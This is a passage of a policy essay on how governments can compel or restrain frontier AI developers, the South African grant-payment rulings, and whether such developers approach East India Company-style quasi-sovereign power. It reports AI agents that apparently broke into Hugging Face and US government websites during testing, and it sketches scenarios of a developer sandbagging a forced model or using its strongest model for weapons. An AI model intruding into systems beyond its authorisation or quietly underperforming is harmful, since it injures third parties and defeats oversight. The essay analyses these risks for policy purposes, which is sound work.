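Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Its best-known section lets the president order a company to accept contracts that he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before its other orders. Wilful refusal is a crime, and a company that obeys is protected if customers sue over late orders. The Pentagon uses these priority orders routinely, mostly for parts and materials. In March 2020 President Trump invoked the Act to make General Motors produce ventilators. President Biden used a different section in 2023 to make developers report on their largest AI models, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

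Hegseth's threat went further, because he wanted to use the Act to change the terms of sale. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier does not provide. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were regular terms, since every military customer had accepted them. The Pentagon could have answered that it wanted the same software with two sentences removed from the contract.

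The Pentagon probably has the stronger case if it orders a company to keep supplying an existing model. An order to train the refusals out of a model is much more doubtful, because it would require the company's engineers to make a new product that the company does not sell. The company could also claim that the First Amendment protects its choices about how a model answers, as it protects a newspaper's choices about what to print. No court has settled whether training a model counts as speech.

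Even under a valid order, an unwilling developer could supply a model that works poorly in ways that are hard to prove, whereas a factory's failure to deliver steel plate is easy to see. Michael's memo described a fear of hidden changes by a hostile supplier, and forcing a developer to supply a model would make that fear more reasonable.

### Export controls

Export controls put pressure on a supplier by restricting which other customers it can serve. Under a 2018 statute, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends listed technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals in the United States. In June 2026 the government used export controls on Anthropic's models, though a year earlier the same administration had declined to enforce Biden's controls on model weights.

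The Commerce Department can require a licence for a product by sending one company a letter, without first publishing a rule, as it did with Nvidia's chips in 2022 and 2025. Congress exempted these decisions from most of the ordinary law on rule-making and judicial review, so a company that objects has few claims apart from constitutional ones.

This can turn into informal licensing. A developer that might receive such a letter has good reason to show officials its models before release and to wait if they object, even where testing is voluntary. Officials need not publish a standard or give reasons, and a developer that fares worse than its rivals may have no decision to appeal. Bargaining can follow, as in August 2025, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for licences. The 2018 statute forbids charging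 a fee for a licence application.

The law sets some limits. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code violated the First Amendment, but it withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. The Commerce Department had long taken the view that letting a foreign customer use software on an American server does not count as exporting it. On that view, the government has firmer authority over copies of a model's weights than over access to a model that stays in an American data centre. A developer could also argue, as Anthropic did over the supply-chain designation, that a control was retaliation for its speech.

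An export control cannot make a company supply the Pentagon with a model, so it helps the Pentagon only as leverage over the company. It also makes dependence worse for other governments. A European ministry that runs its benefits system on an American model could lose access to the model because of a letter from the US government, even if the ministry and the developer had never disagreed.

### Taking over the company

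The government could also take over a supplier, as it did with the railways in December 1917, during the First World War. Congress promised the owners an annual payment based on their average earnings over three earlier years. The government returned the railways in 1920.

A president would almost certainly need a new law to seize a frontier AI developer. In April 1952, Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because no statute allowed the seizure and Congress had declined to grant such a power in 1947. The original Defense Production Act let the government requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953.

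If the government nationalised a large AI developer, the Constitution would require it to pay fair compensation, and the large developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Taking and paying for only a copy of a model's weights would be cheaper, although a court would struggle to price something that no developer sells. The government would then have the current model but not the people who could build the next one. Nationalising the whole company might not secure them either, because engineers may resign and the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans forced labour, prevents the government from keeping them. Nationalisation therefore works better for railways, where most of the value is in track and trains.

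A government can buy influence over a company without controlling it. In August 2025 the United States took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chip maker Intel, using grants it had already promised the company. The government took no board seat, so the stake would not have helped it in a dispute over how the military uses a product.

### The company that paid South Africa's grants

All these tools help the government against its supplier. South African judges have also protected the people who depend on both.

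In 2012 the South African Social Security Agency hired a private company, Cash Paymaster Services, to pay social grants for five years. Millions of pensioners, disabled people and children's carers depended on the money. A losing bidder, AllPay, challenged the award. In November 2013 the Constitutional Court held the award invalid because the agency had not properly checked the winner's claims about black economic participation, and because a confusing change to its requirements for biometric identity checks had left only one bidder in contention.

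An invalid contract ordinarily ends, but if this one had ended at once, nobody could have paid the grants. In its second *AllPay* judgment, in April 2014, the court ordered a new tender and suspended the contract's invalidity in the meantime. It held that Cash Paymaster was performing a constitutional function, because the constitution gives people a right to social assistance. The company therefore had to keep a workable payment system running until another was ready. The court also held that the company had "no right to benefit from an unlawful contract", though it did not have to make a loss. It had to file audited accounts of what it had earned.

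The agency rejected every bid in the new tender and promised to pay the grants itself from April 2017. But it failed to prepare, and a few weeks before the contract was due to expire, it still had no other way of paying about 17 million grants a month. Black Sash, a human rights group, went to the Constitutional Court.

The court's ruling of 17 March 2017 kept the company in service for another twelve months on the terms of the old contract. The company could ask the Treasury to consider a higher price, but it could not set one. The court also required the contract to protect recipients' personal data and to stop anyone from using it to market goods or services to them, after complaints that related firms had sold them loans and airtime. The minister and the agency had to report to the court every three months, and independent experts would check their progress.

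The rulings prevented an interruption that could have left millions of people without food. But the court could not provide a replacement supplier, and in 2018 it had to extend the arrangement again, for six months. It also ordered the minister, Bathabile Dlamini, to pay part of Black Sash's legal costs herself. Recovering money from the company was difficult. In 2019 an appeals court upheld an order for the company to repay about 316 million rand for extra work, but the company went into liquidation the next year.

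### A duty to keep the service running

Suppose an American state uses one developer's model to decide disability claims, and the developer wants to leave, perhaps because it has quarrelled with the governor or wants to retire an old version that few other customers use. A rule modelled on *Black Sash* would require the developer to keep the state's version running, on the existing terms, until the state had a tested replacement. The developer would have to disclose its accounts for the work, and it could not train new models on claimants' files or sell claimants anything. If the model proved dangerous, the developer could ask a court for permission to switch it off early.

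Such a rule would also bind the state, which would have to find a replacement by a fixed date and report its progress. Otherwise, officials who know that a court will keep the old supplier in place have less reason to hurry. Personal costs orders like the one against Dlamini could help, though American judges would rarely impose one on an official.

The rule holds a supplier to terms it has already accepted, so Anthropic would have had to support Claude during the six-month phase-out, with both restrictions still in force. This is close to what Amodei offered, but it is not what Hegseth wanted. The rule would have prevented the Pentagon from using the emergency to obtain an unrestricted model, and Anthropic from using it to demand more money or new limits.

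American judges probably could not copy the South African rulings by themselves, because the US Constitution does not guarantee a pension or a disability payment. A claimant who proved that the developer was a state actor might win a fair hearing, but probably not an order to keep the software running. Legislatures could enact most of the rule by requiring its terms in every contract for software that decides or pays benefits. The statute should let claimants enforce those terms, since an agency that has let the deadline slip is unlikely to sue. It should also make the developer leave a working copy of the model where the state can run it, because a court order to continue does little against a bankrupt company.

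## When a frontier developer starts to hold quasi-sovereign power

A developer that a court can order to keep a benefits system running still answers to somebody. Six questions help to show how close a company has come to quasi-sovereign power:

1. Does it bind people who never agreed to its rules?
2. Can they leave?
3. How much of their lives do its decisions cover?
4. Does it control force, or something that works like force?
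5. Can a public body overrule it in time, meaning before the harm is done?
6. Does it profit from its own decisions?

A developer holds quasi-sovereign power only when the people subject to its decisions haven't meaningfully consented, can't easily leave, and have no adequate oversight to protect them. Wide scope, force and profit affect how much harm this power can do and how hard the firm will fight to keep it, but they don't create it by themselves. A supermarket chain, for example, profits from nearly everything it decides without holding quasi-sovereign power.

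The table gives short answers for the East India Company in Bengal, for an electricity company in Pennsylvania like the one that cut off Catherine Jackson's service, and for a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

| Question | East India Company, about 1770 | Regulated utility | Frontier developer, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binds people without consent? | Yes, through taxes | Partly: customers sign up, but cannot bargain | Rarely, though it exposes non-users to risks |
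| Can they leave? | Only by fleeing | Only by moving house | Users can; people whose employer or government chose the model often cannot |
| Scope | Taxes, war, trade and much else in one region | One service in one area | Very many subjects, few binding decisions |
| Force or an equivalent? | About 30,000 soldiers | No, but it can cut off supply | No soldiers, but models that can break into computers |
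| Can a public body overrule it in time? | No | Yes, often in advance | Washington can stop a product; work inside the company is much harder to stop |
| Profits from its decisions? | Yes | Yes, at a rate the state limits | Yes, limited mainly by competition |

### The rules developers write

The East India Company taxed the people of Bengal without their consent. They numbered roughly 20 million, according to The Jackpot's *The AI Raj*, which reprints part of a 2025 essay by the political scientist Allison Stanger. A Pennsylvania household, by contrast, chooses to have electricity, but on terms that a state commission has approved and no customer can change.

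OpenAI has more weekly users than any country has people, except India and China, and its usage rules apply to all of those users. The company writes and changes the rules, decides who has broken them and can close offenders' accounts. A state that worked this way would be a dictatorship, but OpenAI's users accept the rules when they sign up, and the usual penalty is losing the service.

Developers also publish documents that set out how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own instructions first, then those of businesses that build on the model, then the user's. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. Abiri's objection that good internal procedures cannot authorise a company to govern applies to these documents too. Facebook's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts, illustrates the problem. Stanger (2026) recounts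 in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* that Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the speech rules in January 2025 without consulting the board.

A user whose question a model refuses to answer is usually no worse off than before. The documents a developer writes to govern its model matter more to a person who never opened an account, such as a claimant whose file an agency gives to Claude. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution contains an unusual limit, which bars Claude from helping anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate control over a society. But Anthropic can rewrite that limit, and outsiders cannot easily check how well training has made Claude follow it.

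Developers also decide how much risk other people should run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2026 that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026) replies in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected him to make that choice, and cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation. But exposing people to a risk is different from giving them orders, so a developer is still far from the East India Company on the question of consent.

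### Who can leave

People in Bengal could flee, and many did. In November 1772 Warren Hastings told the company's directors that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, yet the net revenue for 1771 was higher than for 1768. One reason was a levy that made surviving villagers cover the rents of neighbours who had died or fled. A Pennsylvania customer today can choose who generates her electricity, but she has to move to escape the company that owns the wires.

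Leaving a developer is much easier than leaving a state. In June, *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) described ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as a few months apart in capability for the previous couple of years. Stanger thinks leaving is harder than it looks, because users cannot take months of conversations and corrections to a rival. She wants people to be able to move this history as they move a phone number. Losing it is mostly a nuisance for now, but it will matter more as agents take over people's email and accounts. Portability does not help people whose bank, employer or government chose the model.

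The three kinds of company differ more in scope. The East India Company collected the taxes, commanded the soldiers and bought the cloth, so a Bengal weaver might deal with it several times a week. A utility supplies one service. A developer's model helps with homework, contracts, medical questions and code, but most of what it produces is advice that the reader can ignore. Watson describes a deeper kind of reach, in which the largest technology companies set the conditions under which other businesses can make money at all. That description fits an app store better than a chatbot, though AI agents that shop for their users could change this.

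### Software that works like force

A model that finds security flaws is the closest thing most frontier developers have to a weapon. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit software weaknesses, according to Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?*. The company offered it to about 50 vetted partners. In September OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but at first reserve the strongest cyber capabilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

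These choices determine who can repair their systems first. A bank among the 50 could search its own software for flaws with the best tool available while a competitor waited. If a government agency had given the bank that advantage, the competitor could have asked for reasons and perhaps gone to court. A private company may generally choose its customers, so the competitor can only ask it to reconsider. Stanger concedes that holding the model back may have been responsible, but she objects that one firm decided alone, without public deliberation or accountability. Public deliberation over each partner would have been too slow, but published criteria and an independent person to hear complaints would meet much of her objection.

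Developers do not always control what their models attack. In July OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI's agents also got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). The East India Company likewise had to answer for attacks by Clive that it had not ordered. The main US computer crime statute is a poor fit for such accidents because it punishes intentional access, so a victim would probably have to sue for negligence.

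Satellites are a clearer case of private control over force. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, also runs Starlink, the satellite network that Ukraine's army came to rely on after Russian strikes destroyed ground communications in 2022. That year Elon Musk declined to enable coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea because he feared escalation, which reportedly thwarted a Ukrainian naval drone operation. In an essay carried by DT Next, William Dalrymple, a historian of the East India Company, compares this to the company's directors deciding which Indian ruler to fight. Ukraine could not overrule Musk, but the Pentagon partly addressed the problem in 2023 by buying Starlink service for Ukraine under its own contract.

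### The cryptography decision

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided how much to reveal about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps internet messages private and proves who sent them. Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

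Anthropic had published similar work earlier in the year. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. On 30 November the company released four papers about a theoretical quantum attack on two of the new standards. None of those results threatened a system in use, whereas the December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now. That seems a sensible basis for deciding what to publish. In each case, though, the company was the first to judge what was safe to publish.

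There are good reasons to withhold such a discovery. Security researchers normally warn the maker of a faulty product before they publish, but no single maker can repair a mathematical weakness, and replacing the cryptography takes years. IBM once withheld a similar discovery without becoming a sovereign. In 1974 its researchers knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects US government networks. IBM had designed a cipher to resist the attack, and that cipher became the US standard. Two Israeli researchers published the method about sixteen years later.

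The secrecy of 2026 has left more people uncertain. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that on 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", while its joint statement with two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. A hospital cannot tell whether its systems use an affected method. Bitcoin fell by more than 25 per cent between 1 and 5 December.

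Officials helped manage the announcement. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the White House shared the companies' statement together with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The companies therefore did not act independently of the government, but it could take part only because they had told it. No general US law requires a company to report a weakness it finds in a public cipher. In *Who Governs the People Who Can Break the Internet?*, Komaitis (2026) worries that one company that kept such a discovery to itself could leave everyone else exposed.

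Telling the government still leaves a conflict of interest, because an agency that reads other countries' messages can use a weakness that nobody else knows about. In 2017 the White House published rules for weighing that use against the public interest when agencies learn of security flaws, but the joint statement does not mention those rules. It also does not mention other governments, though foreign banks and ministries probably use the same cryptography.

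Komaitis contrasts this with the response in 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of NSA surveillance. That August, the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a mailing list about the problem. By May 2014, after more than a thousand emails about the final text, it had adopted the principle that engineers should treat mass monitoring as an attack. The comparison is a little unfair, because posting a working attack to an open mailing list would be dangerous. It does suit later decisions, such as how quickly to replace an affected method. A duty to report the discovery itself in confidence to a civilian agency would address the problem of a company staying silent.

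### Stopping a product and stopping a laboratory

Governments can stop a developer's product quickly, whereas London needed ten months just to get an answer from Bengal. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to switch off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for everyone three days after their release, because it could not separate foreign users from Americans. According to Fried, the government lifted the controls within weeks, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and to give officials access to future models before release. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority kept ChatGPT out of the country for about a month.

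A utility's regulator can act before harm occurs. Pennsylvania's commission can delay a general price rise for up to seven months while it examines the figures, and a utility normally needs the commission's permission to cut off a poor household in winter.

Oversight is weakest inside a developer's laboratory. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) note that the intrusions of summer 2026 happened during research and testing, before the public could use the models. According to Stanger, the voluntary federal scheme gives officials up to 30 days with a model before release. That leaves out whatever the developer does with it in the preceding months. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body, modelled on the stockbrokers' regulator FINRA, that would test models and might eventually have to approve them before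 release in the United States. This would strengthen the tests, but they might still come too late for accidents during development.

Foreign governments are in an even weaker position. An official French advisory council described the June shutdown as "the materialization of the kill switch". The episode showed the French that Anthropic had a superior, but one in Washington. Whether a firm holds quasi-sovereign power can therefore depend on whose residents are affected, as it did in 1770, when the Crown had authority over the East India Company but nobody in Bengal did.

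### Decisions that pay

The East India Company's shareholders pushed up their dividends once Bengal's taxes came in. Regulators limit a utility's return, but the utility still has an incentive to seek more profit. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a company whose permitted profit depends on its investment has a reason to build more than it needs.

No regulator caps a frontier developer's profit, and a model it holds back earns less, so Anthropic and OpenAI deserve some credit for limiting access. But holding back a dangerous model can also reassure governments and investors, and Axios reported that both companies were preparing potentially record-breaking stock market listings. A listing would force them to disclose more about their finances, but public shareholders might be less patient with a delayed release. Advance knowledge of a model's findings can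 be valuable, as when the government's warning about the cryptography findings helped move the price of Bitcoin. A rule barring staff who know of such findings from trading would cost little and be easy to defend.

### Is this the East India Company again?

Several recent writers think frontier developers already hold quasi-sovereign power or soon will. Stanger calls the new arrangement the "AI Raj", after British rule in India. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), she compares the East India Company's gradual takeover of India with the speed at which the Department of Government Efficiency moved into American public life. Her main argument is that a congressional inquiry takes months or years, while a company can change its software overnight.

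*The Invisible Charter* makes a similar case about countries that cannot audit, replicate or refuse frontier models. It argues that these countries build the models into their own services and come to depend on them, and that the developer's norms gradually replace their own. Its remedies include fairer access to computing power, disclosure of how models behave, and guarantees that a country can leave. The step from dependence to replaced norms is the doubtful one. A ministry can rely on a foreign model for translation without letting it decide policy, much as it can use foreign accounting software. The danger is greater where the ministry no longer has staff who could decide policy themselves.

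Dalrymple also describes corporate influence on domestic politics. By his count, around 40 per cent of British members of parliament held East India Company shares, and the largest American technology firms spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025. He overstates one part of the parallel when he writes that the company's charter let it wage war from the start, since Elizabeth's charter contained no explicit power to do so. The gradual growth of the company's powers is a better warning.

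One argument against calling frontier developers quasi-sovereign is that they have no conquered territory, standing army or power to tax. None is close to running a town except SpaceX, whose managers hold two of Starbase's three commission seats. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, cite the scholar Coroado, who does not expect technology companies to replace states, because economic power need not aim at political power and cannot always substitute for it. She does think that their wealth may let companies capture or ignore political institutions. Singh and Reuel reject the idea that states and AI companies are in a contest one side must win, because governments subsidise the companies, which supply governments with surveillance, weapons and economic growth.

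Taxation is the most important of these missing powers. The East India Company could pay its soldiers with taxes that Bengal's farmers had no right to withhold, so it could survive even if they hated it, whereas a developer has to keep persuading customers and investors to give it money. The lack of territory matters too, because a developer's staff and data centres are always on land that some state controls.

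The state's power to stop a product is a strong objection to the comparison, but it is weaker than it seems, because a state that can act may choose not to, or may act for reasons other than protecting the public. Dalrymple accepts that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows the American state "retains the whip hand when it chooses to crack it". He also observes that Parliament intervened in 1773 to restrain a company's violence, while the Trump administration intervened to remove limits that a company had placed on itself. No developer met the conditions for quasi-sovereign power in December 2026, at least within the United States. The comparison is most useful for explaining how a firm could come to meet them.

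### What would carry a developer across the line

Anthropic and OpenAI separately found cryptographic weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that neither was far ahead. As long as neither is, a customer who rejects one developer's terms can go to another. Competition, consumer law and export controls still work, and a government can keep a second supplier ready.

The answer on consent would probably change first, once a public office let one company's model decide benefit claims. Claimants could still sue the agency, and a legislature could still impose a duty to keep the service running. An unavoidable charge on purchases through one company's shopping agent would be a similar step. Competition authorities would be slow to act, but a legislature could cap the charge as it caps a utility's prices.

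A lasting technical lead would be more serious because a government could no longer switch to a comparable supplier. Cotra describes how this could happen. Once AI does most of the work of improving AI, progress speeds up, so a lead of a few months could become an enormous difference in ability. Two warning signs would be that rivals stop catching up within months and that the leader uses much stronger models internally than it sells. An antitrust case could take longer than the lead took to grow. Governments would still have some control over what the leader needs. Singh and Reuel list chips, computing power and energy among the things a state could restrict.

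Cotra suggests requiring developers to sell to anyone whatever model they use themselves. This would stop a company from keeping its best model for its own advantage, but it conflicts with the December decision. A developer should not sell a model that can find weaknesses in the internet's cryptography to everyone who asks. A narrower rule could give access to government testers and several independent research groups, as long as someone other than the developer chose them.

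The state's own defences would change next. Cotra imagines a developer so far ahead that only its own AI could protect people from that AI. The police and the military would then depend on the company they might need to restrain. Officials would keep their legal powers to overrule the company, and the arrangement might pass the subordination test, but they could not safely use those powers. Restraints that work at this stage have to be in place beforehand. One is a working copy of the model on government systems, as the Pentagon had with Claude. Another is Cotra's proposal that developers train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them to do otherwise. Only an inspector with access to the training could confirm that a developer had done this, and the auditors whom companies are hiring under the White House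 accord could do so if their contracts covered it.

A developer could also keep its strongest model to itself and use it to build weapons, which Cotra thinks plausible if progress is fast enough. Court orders and export controls work mainly on companies that obey them. If a developer disobeyed, a government would have to act on its staff, buildings and electricity supply. Data centres worldwide will need about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to a forecast that Singh and Reuel cite, so a large data centre cannot be hidden or run for long on its own generators. Cutting the power might be the quickest way left to restrain the developer, but a regulated utility is not normally allowed to disconnect a customer who pays. A legislature that wants this option would have to specify in advance who can order a disconnection and how soon a judge must review the order.
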